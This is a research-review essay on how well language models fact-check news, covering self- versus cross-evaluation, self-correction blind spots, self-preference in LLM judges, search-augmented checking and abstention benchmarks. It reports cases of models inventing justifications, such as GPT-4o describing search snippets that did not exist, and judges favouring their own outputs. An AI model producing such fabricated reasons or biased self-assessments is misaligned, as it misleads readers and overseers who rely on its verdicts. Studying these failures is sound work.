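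The tests also don't measure whether a model approves mistakes it made unintentionally. Five of the 12 require deliberately flawed text, such as a correct answer with a wrong explanation, and a model scores well by recognising the flaw.

The link depends heavily on one of these five tests, in which the model is asked to write a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then to judge whether the explanation is incomplete. A high score on this test means that the model criticised its own text. Without the test, the coefficient falls to 0.617 and is no longer significant ($p = 0.24$). The study gives a good reason not to treat self-agreement as a sign of reliability, but it does little to explain why GPT-4o accepted its own false claims.

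### Sorting the false claims by where they came from

The news study could test the shared-belief explanation with little extra work. Across the four pairings, the checkers accepted false claims 55 times at temperature 0. The researchers have the original requests, so they could look up which of those claims they had planted and which the generator had added. The claim they quote about the Chopin competition on 25 October 2021 could have come from either source.

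An error that the generator added may be something false that the model learned, or a detail it made up to fill out the story and would write differently next time. To tell these apart, researchers could borrow the method of Tan and colleagues and turn each false claim into a question, such as "In what year did Sabalenka win her first Australian Open title?" They would ask the generator each question 15 times, in fresh sessions and without showing it the article. If the generator gives the article's wrong answer every time, it has probably learned the error. If its answers vary, it was probably guessing, and if it gives the right answer, it had the knowledge to reject the claim.

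Both models would then check all the claims, and the researchers would compare false acceptance rates within each group. If false acceptances come from mistakes that generator and checker share, self-evaluation should do worse than cross-evaluation on the learned errors and about as well on the planted ones. If self-evaluation did similarly worse on errors that the generator can correct when asked directly, that would need a different explanation, such as a bias toward its own writing.

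## Testing whether authorship changes the verdict

A model might accept its own false claims more readily than another model does, even if it holds no false belief about them. It might miss an error in its own turns of a conversation, or judge text more leniently when the prompt says it wrote that text. It might also rate text in its own style more favourably, even when the prompt doesn't say who wrote it.

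The prompts in the news study make it unlikely that the text's place in the conversation or an authorship label explains the results. Yao and colleagues put each article or claim inside a request to verify it, so the text never appeared as the model's own words. They described a claim as "extracted from a news report" and named no author. That description may have made the checkers more trusting, but it was the same in all four pairings, so it can't explain a difference between self-evaluation and cross-evaluation, though the text's style still could.

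A newsroom could easily build a pipeline in which the conversation and the label do matter, for example by asking a model to write an article and then check it in the same session.

### Errors in the model's own turn

In a chat with a language model, hidden markers identify each turn as the user's or the model's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct an error less often when it is in their own turn. In the simplest test, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the wrong answer is 3. Tsui put this answer, in the same wording, either in the model's turn, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model then replied to. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own turn, the failure can't be due to a lack of knowledge.

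Tsui measures the difference with what he calls the self-correction blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}$$

A value of 0 means the position of the error makes no difference, and a value of 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own turn. Across 14 open-weight models that don't reason before answering, the average was 0.645.

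This table shows how often, on average, the models reached the right answer. The trivial questions and school mathematics contained planted errors, while the harder mathematics contained errors that language models had made themselves. The last column shows the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Test | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Model's turn, plus "Wait" |
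|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions (286) | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics (1,313) | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics (448) | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could usually correct the error but didn't start looking for it. However, every answer in these tests was wrong, so the tests don't measure whether "Wait" also makes a model abandon right answers, which an editor would need to know before using it.

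Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five standard datasets for training models to follow instructions, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that signal a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median number of such words per example is 30 in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets, the model's blind spot shrank by 76.0%.

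Models that reason before answering had a small blind spot or none. Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of errors in its own turn with reasoning off and 84.3% with reasoning on. The blind spot is therefore probably much smaller in current models than in GPT-4o's generation.

The experiment is limited as a test of fact-checking because Tsui inserted the errors and didn't ask the models to check anything. Since the models hadn't written the errors, he draws conclusions only about the effect of conversational role, not authorship. A model has to respond to a user's message, but it can stop after an error in its own turn, as one did after "The answer is 3". It might still have called that answer wrong if asked.

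Tsui also tested errors that small models had made themselves. When he moved these into the user's turn, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 5.3% of 76 errors and Llama 3.1 8B corrected 10.8% of 130. These are shares of all errors, while the 64.5% is a relative drop in accuracy, so they aren't directly comparable.

Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, but these figures are weak evidence that position matters. He selected errors that the models had left uncorrected, so their success rate in their own turn was necessarily zero, and any second attempt at the same questions would probably get a few right. On the other hand, a model got credit only for finding the right answer, while a fact-checker just has to reject the error.

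An earlier experiment produced much higher rates. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions, such as whether 9,677 is a prime number. GPT-4 said it wasn't, because 13 × 745 = 9,677. In fact, 9,677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9,685. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 correctly said no.

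The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" before working anything out, then invented facts to support that answer. The researchers call this *snowballing*. In new sessions, ChatGPT identified 67% of its false supporting claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%. A tendency to answer "no" would also have produced high scores, because all the claims were false.

These rates probably differ from Tsui's because the models made different kinds of errors. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had invented simple claims to defend a hasty answer, while Tsui's small models may have been unable to solve the problems. Zhang and colleagues also required the models only to reject the claim, not to give the right answer.

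Writing a news article on request puts a model under similar pressure. Once it has written that a volcano erupted near Worcester, it has to add details that fit, whatever it learned in training about the geology of Massachusetts. It may well reject those details if they are later presented as somebody else's text, as they were in the news study. That study's low error rates are therefore a poor guide to how accurately GPT-4o would check an article it had just written in the same session.

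*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models often rate an output more favourably when it appears in their own turn, but mainly when they actually produced it.

Telling a model who wrote an answer can also affect whether it sticks with that answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model tended to stick with its earlier answer when that answer was visible. When the researchers told the model that the earlier answer came from another model, showing it made no significant difference. The model changed its answer 33.2% of the time with the earlier answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden.

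### Author labels

The best test of author labels is by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, choose story elements instead of writing text, so that writing style couldn't affect the ratings. Each model picked 20 elements for a good story from a list of 200, and did this 30 times. All ten then rated the selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities.

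Without labels, seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. The researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge severity, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The models' average preference for their own selections was then 0.003 points.

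The label test used pairs of selections that a judge had rated about equally, one its own and one by another model. The judge saw each selection twice, once described as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false. The labels omitted company names because, in an earlier experiment, the name Claude had raised scores and the name Gemini had lowered them, which could reflect reputation.

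Judges rated selections 0.43 points higher on average when told the selections were their own than when told they were another model's. The true author made a difference of only 0.02 points, and the label had the same effect whether it was true or false. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label, but they differed in which label moved their ratings away from those they gave without labels. Claude Opus 4.7 rated selections 0.28 points higher when told they were its own and about the same when told they were another model's. GPT-5.5's ratings did not change under the "own" label but fell by 0.34 points under the other.

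It's unclear whether these labels would affect a verdict on a fact. Choosing story elements has no right answer, so a judge relies mostly on taste, and Chae and colleagues say they have not tested tasks with verifiable answers. They repeated the label test with 90 research proposals, which a separate model had rewritten to reduce differences in style. The "own" label raised the overall rating by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility rating by 0.12. Feasibility is arguably the closest to a factual question of the qualities they rated, so the label would not necessarily make a fact-checker more lenient.

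A small pilot on a task with checkable answers found practically no label effect. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) gave GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku corrections to a draft, which they described either as the model's own or as another AI model's. A program had confirmed that each correction fixed a real fault. The models accepted 44.3% of corrections when the draft was labeled as their own and 43.5% when it was labeled as another model's. With only 35 corrections to 11 drafts, the uncertainty was about 9.5 points either way, so this result doesn't contradict Chae and colleagues. The two experiments also used different models and tasks.

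Until someone tests labels on factual claims, the sensible course for a newsroom is to leave them out of the prompt. That costs nothing.

### A preference for the model's own style

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote more than its quality warrants. Researchers usually look for it by showing a judge two unlabelled responses to the same request, one of them its own, and asking which is better. Because the judge's own response may be the better one, they also need a way to distinguish bias from accurate judgement.

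Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compare the judge with a panel of three other models. Let $\delta$ be the true difference in quality between the judge's response and its rival's, and $b$ the judge's bias. Their measure is

$$\text{bias score} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ converts a difference in quality into a probability of winning, and the average runs over all the requests. In practice, they subtract the share of wins the panel gives the judge's responses from the share the judge gives itself. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, preferred its own responses 52.3% of the time in one comparison, but the panel preferred them 54.5% of the time, so the model was slightly hard on itself.

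Their results suggest that style affects the bias. When another model rewrote both responses in the same "attractive" style, the bias score fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had not been further trained to follow instructions, and from 3.3% to 1.4% for the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that replacing just two words in a response with synonyms made judges worse at recognising it as their own and less likely to choose it when it was the wrong one.

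But a weak judge can appear biased even if it has no preference for its own text. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* deals with this by replacing the judge's own text. The researchers take a request on which the judge's response was worse than a rival's, and measure the probability that the judge chooses its own response anyway. They then put another model's inferior response in its place and measure again. Self-preference is the average difference,

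$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[s(\text{own inferior response}) - s(\text{another model's inferior response})\right]$$

where $s$ is the probability that the judge chooses that response over the rival's. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained.

Chen and colleagues gave the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, a bias score of 41.7%, compared with 2.1% for the version with 14 billion, and concluded that larger models are less biased. In the replacement test, on requests from the same collection, the small model chose its own inferior responses 49.8% of the time, but it chose other models' inferior responses just as often, so it was practically guessing. The larger model chose its own inferior responses 24.9% of the time, 9.2 points more than it chose other models', so by this measure only the larger model was biased toward its own responses.

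The same test casts doubt on part of the work with synonyms. When the researchers repeated that experiment's setup, two of the three judges preferred other models' wrong answers to their own, by 6.5 and 7.6 points. Replacing words with synonyms may therefore have improved those judges' verdicts for some reason other than hiding the author.

The self-preference that remains after the correction depends on the task. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, three judges still favoured their own inferior answers by 9.1 to 12.3 points. On summaries of news articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models'. Each task resembles part of the news study, TruthfulQA in testing truth and summarisation in using news text, but their results are opposite. In both tasks, other models labelled which response was better,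 so some of the difference could come from the labels.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared only responses that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as about equal in quality. They measured bias as how often a judge chose its own response in both orders of presentation, minus how often it chose a given response in pairs written by other models. GLM-4.5-Air, a later relative of GLM-4, chose its own response 51.0% of the time against a baseline of 41.5%, a bias of 9.5 points in its own favour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of 22.9 points against itself. Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models' responses and three did neither.

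These figures depend on the two scoring models. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges the kind of response it writes more strictly than they do, its verdicts would look biased against its own work. Still, results this varied make it implausible that all models generally favor their own text. Żatuchin, reviewing the research in October 2026, describes the effect as real but small, varying by model and largely due to style.

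Self-preference may also be weaker when the question is about facts. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), GPT and LLaMA models preferred factually correct text 73% to 78% of the time, but their own text only 45% to 58% of the time, where 50% means no preference. The models are old, but the result makes sense because a judge that can identify the true text has less reason to rely on style.

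Jin and colleagues found that the self effect with medical images was stronger for wrong answers than for right ones. A preference for style can't easily explain this, because it should favour both about equally. The difference points to something about the errors themselves, such as a shared misreading of the image.

Guey and Bougault then tested real authorship, using a program to check what was right. Models wrote drafts under instructions the program could check, such as writing entirely in capitals or including a certain word. The researchers kept the drafts that broke an instruction and found one small edit for each that the program confirmed as a fix. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in its original conversation, and a model from another company did the same in a new conversation.

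Over 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so there is no sign that models defend their own drafts, though a small effect in either direction is possible. Of the 39 reasons the writing models gave for rejecting an edit, 38 were about a fault in it, such as a name that spoiled a limerick's rhyme, and one was a preference for the original.

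A different model may be stricter, so the comparison has the same problem as the error rates in the news study. Writers from all four model families rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of edits, while the models they were compared with rejected between 8.8% and 43.6%. Comparing each writer with the same model in a new session would have removed this problem.

This result is compatible with Tsui's, even though the writers accepted most corrections to drafts that were in their own turns. Tsui's models had to notice the error without being asked, while these models only had to evaluate a correction that somebody offered. A request to fact-check an article falls in between, because it tells the model to look for errors but not where they are. Guey and Bougault didn't test factual claims.

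Yao and colleagues didn't test whether style affected the verdicts. The loss of style in reworded claims could explain why GLM-4 was lenient mainly towards its own whole articles, but not why GPT-4o was lenient mainly towards its own claims. The direction of self-preference differs between models, but this doesn't explain GPT-4o's result, because a model that favours its own style should do so most in whole articles, which retain more of it.

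### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test all these explanations together by showing checkers the same claims in different forms. One form would be the generator's original sentence, with any missing dates and places supplied separately to keep the style intact. Another would be a paraphrase by a model that is neither a generator nor a checker, and a person would confirm that the meaning hadn't changed.

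Each sentence and its paraphrase would then appear in four settings:

- in the user's message, with no author named
- in the user's message, described as the checker's own
- in the user's message, described as another language model's
- in the checker's own earlier turn, with no author named

In every setting, the user's final request would ask, in the same words, whether the claim is true. This avoids the problem in Tsui's design, where nobody asked the model to check. Each checker would judge every version of every claim in a new session, whether or not it wrote the claim, so that the true author varies independently of the label and the setting. With two checkers and 1,000 claims, half from each generator, this comes to 16,000 verdicts.

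The explanations make different predictions about the false claims:

| Cause of leniency | When the checker accepts more false claims | Effect of paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the conversation | The claim is in its own turn, whoever wrote it | None |
| Author label | The prompt calls the claim its own, whoever wrote it | None |
| Own style | It wrote the claim, even with no label | The difference shrinks |
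| Shared false belief | It wrote the claim and learned the error in training | None |

To measure the effect of style, let $a_{\text{own}}$ be the false acceptance rate when the generator checks its own claims and $a_{\text{other}}$ the rate when the other model checks the same claims, both with no author named and the claim in the user's message. Then

$$\text{style effect} = (a_{\text{own}} - a_{\text{other}})_{\text{original}} - (a_{\text{own}} - a_{\text{other}})_{\text{paraphrased}}$$

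Suppose the generator accepts 12% of its false claims in the original wording and the other model accepts 5%. After paraphrasing, the rates are 8% and 5%. The gap shrinks from 7 points to 3, so style accounts for 4 points. The other 3 could come from a shared false belief or from one model being stricter than the other. Averaging over both generators would cancel the difference in strictness.

The test also needs true claims. A checker that is lenient because of the setting, the label or the style should accept more of them, while a false belief should make it reject some. For example, a model that has learned the wrong year for Sabalenka's first Australian Open title will tend to accept that year and reject the right one. Sorting the false claims into planted and learned errors, as described earlier, would make this prediction more specific, because a preference for style should apply to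 both kinds.

The effects of who wrote a claim and whose turn it appears in could also interact. If *Self-Attribution Bias* is right, moving a claim into the checker's own turn will change the verdict most when the checker wrote the claim. The design can detect this because it also places other models' claims in the checker's turn.

The main practical difficulty is the rarity of false acceptances, which ranged from 1.5% to 5.5% of false claims in the news study. Researchers comparing two separate groups of false claims would need about 1,000 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5.5% to 3%, by a standard calculation that treats claims as independent. They would need fewer if they showed every checker the same claims in all versions, or if they chose harder claims, such as a date that is wrong by one day.

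## Adding search results to the checker

GPT-4o and GLM-4 checked each other's claims from memory. In another experiment, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o check its own 697 claims with Google results for each one. With the search results, it abstained far less often and got many more claims right, but it also made nearly three times as many mistakes.

### One search per claim

The researchers sent each claim as a search query to Serper, a service that returns Google results. They kept up to five text results, preferring those with a title, a link and a detailed snippet, the short extract shown under a link in search results. They also turned entries from Google's database of people, places and things into snippets. GPT-4o received the snippets but not the pages they came from.

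GPT-4o received the claim and the snippets, with instructions to judge from the snippets whether the claim was "accurate or false" and to explain why. The prompt had no third option, although GPT-4o could still decline to give a verdict. By contrast, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) included a "Not enough information" label in its prompt for cases where the supplied material was irrelevant.

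The prompt also changed when search results were added. The prompt for checking from memory gave the date as 1 August 2024 and asked for a short answer, while the published search prompt has no date and asks for a reasoned explanation. Wording alone can have a large effect, as it did on GPT-5's abstentions in the experiment by Ghafoor and colleagues. Some of the change in GPT-4o's verdicts may therefore be due to the prompt rather than the Google results.

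Because of the cost, Yao and colleagues tested only GPT-4o on its own claims and assumed that the results would generalise. Nobody knows whether retrieval narrows the gap between self-evaluation and cross-evaluation. It might, because a search result can correct a wrong date that GPT-4o learned and would otherwise accept. But GPT-4o might also interpret an ambiguous snippet as agreeing with what it has already learned. Finding out would require testing all four pairings of generator and checker, with both checkers given the same saved search results.

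### More verdicts and more mistakes

This table compares GPT-4o's verdicts on its own claims at temperature 0, with and without search results.

| Outcome | True claims, memory | True claims, search | False claims, memory | False claims, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with sound reasons or none | 143 | 111 | 201 | 371 |
| Correct, with wrong reasons | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Wrong | 4 | 24 | 29 | 68 |
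| Abstention | 18 | 29 | 297 | 83 |

Over all the claims, GPT-4o's abstentions fell from 315 to 112. Correct verdicts with sound reasons or none rose from 344 to 482, and wrong verdicts rose from 33 to 92. Calculated coverage rose from 54.8% to 83.9%, and the calculated error rate among verdicts rose from 8.6% to 15.7%. In total, GPT-4o gave 203 more verdicts and made 59 more mistakes.

With search results, the share of false claims that GPT-4o judged correctly, giving either sound reasons or none, rose from 38% to 70%, but the share of true claims it judged correctly fell from 87% to 67%. It also abstained on more true claims than before. Among the claims on which it gave a verdict, its calculated error rate rose from 12.3% to 15.1% for false claims and from 2.7% to 17.6% for true ones.

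A likely reason is that many of the true claims were background facts, such as Sabalenka's nationality, that GPT-4o could already judge correctly without search results. Since it was prompted to base its verdict on the snippets, it may have disregarded correct information from its training whenever the snippets were unhelpful. Yao and colleagues didn't test this.

GPT-4o's lead over a program that always answers "false" was also smaller with search results. When GPT-4o judged claims from memory, its error rate was less than a quarter of the program's. On the claims it judged with search results, GPT-4o was wrong 15.7% of the time, while the program would have been wrong 23% of the time.

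### Where the wrong verdicts came from

Yao and colleagues attributed 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 10 to searches that returned nothing and 27 to faulty reasoning. If better searching had corrected all 65 search-related errors, the calculated error rate would have been 4.6%.

One example of irrelevant results concerns Bruce Liu, who won the International Chopin Piano Competition in Warsaw in 2021. The claim was that he played Chopin's Piano Concerto No. 1 in the final round on 25 October. GPT-4o labelled this false because a snippet listed Liu with Concerto No. 2, although he did play No. 1 in the final. The snippet had the right pianist and composer, but a checker that can't open the page can't easily tell which performance a snippet describes.

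GPT-4o's verdict may still have been correct, even though its reason was wrong. The competition was over by 25 October, and Yao and colleagues treat that date as an error in another claim about the event. By the same standard, this claim is also false. They list the example among their error cases but don't give the claim's label.

In another of their examples, the error probably began when someone reworded the claim, though it looks like a search failure. A generated story reported three shark attacks off Maine in the summer of 2024, and one claim was that "the first shark attack" took place at Old Orchard Beach on 30 June. The search results mentioned an earlier fatal attack in Casco Bay, so GPT-4o called the claim false. It had taken "first" to mean the first ever in Maine, whereas the article presumably meant the first of the three. A search engine can't supply that context, because it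 exists only in the article.

In the example of faulty reasoning, GPT-4o checked the true claim that Aryna Sabalenka was the second seed at the 2024 Australian Open. It first called the claim false. It then quoted a snippet that described her as ranked No. 2, reasoned that seeding normally follows the rankings, and concluded that the claim was accurate. A program that takes the verdict from the first sentence of this response would record the wrong one.

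Asking for the reasons before the verdict would probably have prevented this mistake, but a model can contradict itself in other formats too. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 9 billion parameters checking the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model had a passage saying that the holiday honours those contributions. It correctly reasoned that the passage refuted the claim, then entered "supported" as its verdict. A program that checks verdicts against the cited passages found no support for this one and changed it to "not enough information".

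That study separates failures of search from failures of judgement more clearly than the news study does. In one condition, the researchers gave the checker small collections of passages in which the evidence was easy to find. With the simplest search procedure, the system still marked 34 claims "not enough information" when it should have marked them supported or refuted. For 33 of them, the checker already had all the evidence it needed, so more searching could not have fixed the error. It abstained on 15 of these 33, and on the other 18 it gave a verdict that the program overturned.

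### Missing evidence read as disproof

Google returned no results for 114 of GPT-4o's claims, so the list of snippets in the prompt was empty. GPT-4o abstained on only 40 of these claims.

| Search results | Correct, sound reasons or none | Correct, wrong reasons | Wrong | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some (583 claims) | 424 | 5 | 82 | 72 |
| None (114 claims) | 58 | 6 | 10 | 40 |

Yao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o guessed the claim was false because the words "Here are the related search snippets" were followed by nothing. Some of the 74 verdicts may instead have come from the model's memory, but the published counts don't distinguish these from guesses.

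Some of the explanations were certainly invented. One claim quoted Michael Driscoll, the town manager of Watertown, on a development plan. GPT-4o replied that the council president, Mark Sideris, had actually made the statement, but no search result supported this. In another claim, the basketball player Russell Westbrook congratulated "PG" on an amazing career. GPT-4o described what "the provided snippets" contained, though there were none. It reported that Paul George had announced his retirement, but he was still playing.

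Guessing "false" is usually right on this test set because about three-quarters of its claims are false. GPT-4o's calculated error rate among verdicts was 13.5% when the search found nothing and 16.0% when it found something. Making the checker abstain when the search finds nothing would remove 10 wrong verdicts but also 64 correct ones, raising the overall error rate from 15.7% to 16.0%. Anyone who tuned a pipeline on these claims would conclude that guessing is harmless, but in a stream of mostly true news, a checker that guesses "false" when the search finds nothing would reject accurate first reports.

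A stricter prompt can discourage such guesses. The checker in *LLMPEDIA* had to mark a claim "insufficient" whenever the evidence didn't mention its subject, and "refuted" only when the evidence contained a statement that contradicted it. The paper warns that without this rule, a checker treats a lack of evidence as a contradiction and marks too many claims as false.

The rule is too strict in some cases, because a lack of coverage can be good evidence that something didn't happen, as when no news site reports a supposed volcanic eruption. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) uses a more flexible rule: missing evidence justifies a negative answer only if the source is complete for the exact question. For example, a complete list of entrants can prove that a player wasn't in a tournament. Five snippets about Watertown don't meet that condition, so they can't prove that there was no rave.

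Checkers sometimes give a verdict even when the evidence is clearly irrelevant. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) removed the relevant evidence for 300 real claims and left only passages collected for other claims. Their checking procedures still gave verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims. The researchers don't count every such verdict as an error, since a model may have learned the answer in training.

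### Do models abstain when the evidence falls short?

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether 27 models recognise when neither their memory nor their search results contain an answer. The questions were about the video game Minecraft, whose developers keep adding features. The models could search the game's wiki only as it stood on 31 March 2025. Of the 1,000 questions, 700 had answers in that version. The other 300 were about facts from pages created later, so a model should have admitted that it didn't know the answers to those.

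One question is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the old pages mention only leather, iron, gold and diamond. Google's Gemma 4 31B answered that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would therefore provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call Qwen's response *premise denial* and score it as a failure, because the model had no basis for claiming that the item didn't exist.

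Calling the Watertown rave false because no search result mentions it is the same kind of answer. The news study counts that answer as correct if the event was invented. This benchmark would still penalise it, because nothing in the checker's memory or search results justifies it. A real rave that went unreported would be missing from the search results too.

The averages below cover 40 configurations, because the researchers ran some models both with and without reasoning.

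| Measure | No search | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted not knowing, unanswerable questions | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Denied the premise, unanswerable questions | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Accuracy, answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

A single search made the models in the Minecraft test abstain much more often, whereas it made GPT-4o abstain less in the news study. These results are compatible because the models behaved differently without search. GPT-4o abstained on 45% of its claims when working from memory, which left plenty of room for a decrease, while the models in the Minecraft test mostly guessed or denied the premise. Thakur and colleagues also gave the models a sentence to use when they lacked the answer, while Yao and colleagues asked only for "accurate or false".

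It also matters how closely the search results resemble an answer. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), a study of legal questions, models given random passages refused to answer 95% of the time because the passages were obviously unrelated. A search engine looks for pages that resemble the claim, so its unhelpful results may be harder to recognize.

*CLADE* (2026) measured how a near miss affected three small models. When given a page that didn't mention the fact in question, the models abstained more often than when answering from memory, by 28.5 percentage points. When the page gave only the answer's broader category, the increase was 14.7 points, and many of the extra answers were wrong. The snippet about Bruce Liu's other concerto is a similar near miss.

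A model's earlier statements can make it less likely to abstain, which is a concern if a newsroom has it write and check an article in one conversation. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) put a confident answer in the model's earlier turn, then supplied evidence that didn't settle the question. Abstention fell by 31.9 points for Gemma and 6.7 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss, compared with having no earlier answer.

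Newer and larger models can't be relied on to solve this. In the Minecraft test, how often models admitted not knowing after one search was not significantly associated with their size or release date, although larger models answered more of the answerable questions correctly. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which uses a broader set of unanswerable questions, also found that larger models were no better at abstaining.

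Training a model specifically to abstain works, but it also makes the model skip many answerable questions. One small model trained this way abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

### Searching more than once

Current systems often run several searches for one request. Google says in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, can run several related searches and combine the results. Other systems read the first results, identify missing information and search again, or let the model open pages and choose its own queries.

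This could have helped with the claim about Bruce Liu, where one query combined a pianist, a concerto, a competition and a date. A system could search separately for the dates of the final and for Liu's programme, then open the competition's website. It could also detect that the snippet about Concerto No. 2 doesn't show when he played it.

But extra searches also return more passages about similar but wrong subjects. In the Minecraft test, letting models request up to two further searches lowered the rate at which they admitted not knowing by 10 points and raised accuracy by less than one point. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, but after searching further it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. Some of the decline may come from having more to read. For 11 of the models, a single search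 that returned ten passages instead of five lowered the rate from 56.8% to 51.7%.

The test is somewhat unfair to repeated searching because the wiki pages that models could search never contained the missing facts. On the open web, a second query may find facts that the first one missed.

In the study with the Labor Day claim, Pavlíček and colleagues tried several such methods on 293 claims. One method asked the model after each search which fact was still missing, and another had it write up to three questions before searching. A third let it choose what to search for and which passages to read. When the relevant evidence was easy to find, these methods used two to nine times as many model calls as a single search without consistently improving accuracy. When the checker had to search full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, the accuracy of a single search fell by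 17 to 29 points, and none of the methods made up the loss. All the searching relied on one small model, so a stronger one might do better.

### Audits of chatbots that search the web

Audits of commercial chatbots show a similar pattern, with fewer abstentions and more verdicts. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news. It records whether each response repeats the claim, debunks it or gives no answer.

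NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares chatbots' responses in August 2024 with those in August 2025, after the chatbots had gained web search. The share of responses that repeated false claims rose from 18% to 35%, while non-responses fell from 31% to zero. The remaining responses, presumably debunks, rose from 51% to 65%. The error rate calculated without non-responses rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than the near doubling in the title.

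NewsGuard blames the increase on chatbots that treat unreliable websites as credible. But Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that developers had also changed the chatbots to decline fewer prompts, so search may not be the only cause. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims slightly more than 28% of the time. That round used only 10 false claims, so the figure could depend heavily on which ones NewsGuard chose.

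A chatbot that denied every claim would get a perfect score in these audits, since all the claims are false. In a different kind of test, run by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters asked four assistants ordinary questions about the news. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 20% of the answers had significant problems with accuracy and 45% had a significant problem of some kind, most often with sources. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions.

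Some of those answers denied true events. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Google's Gemini replied that none had been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned. Microsoft's Copilot contradicted itself, much as GPT-4o did about the second seed, by naming Francis as the current pope and giving the date of his death in the same answer.

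More recent results are better, at least for false claims that professional fact-checkers have already examined. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions based on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. Half the questions assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and NPR counted muddled answers as failures. The summaries at the top of search pages did worse.

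Some failures began with a fake source. Meta AI repeated a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment there, and attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report, but pro-Russian sites had circulated a video that imitated it. The chatbot didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

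The news study could hardly test for this danger, because the researchers had only just requested the false stories and few websites would have repeated them. If a network of websites had copied the story of the Watertown rave, the same search might have returned five pages confirming it. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This is a particular risk for local news, where the only reliable source may be a town office that has published nothing about the event.

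## Choosing a second model as checker

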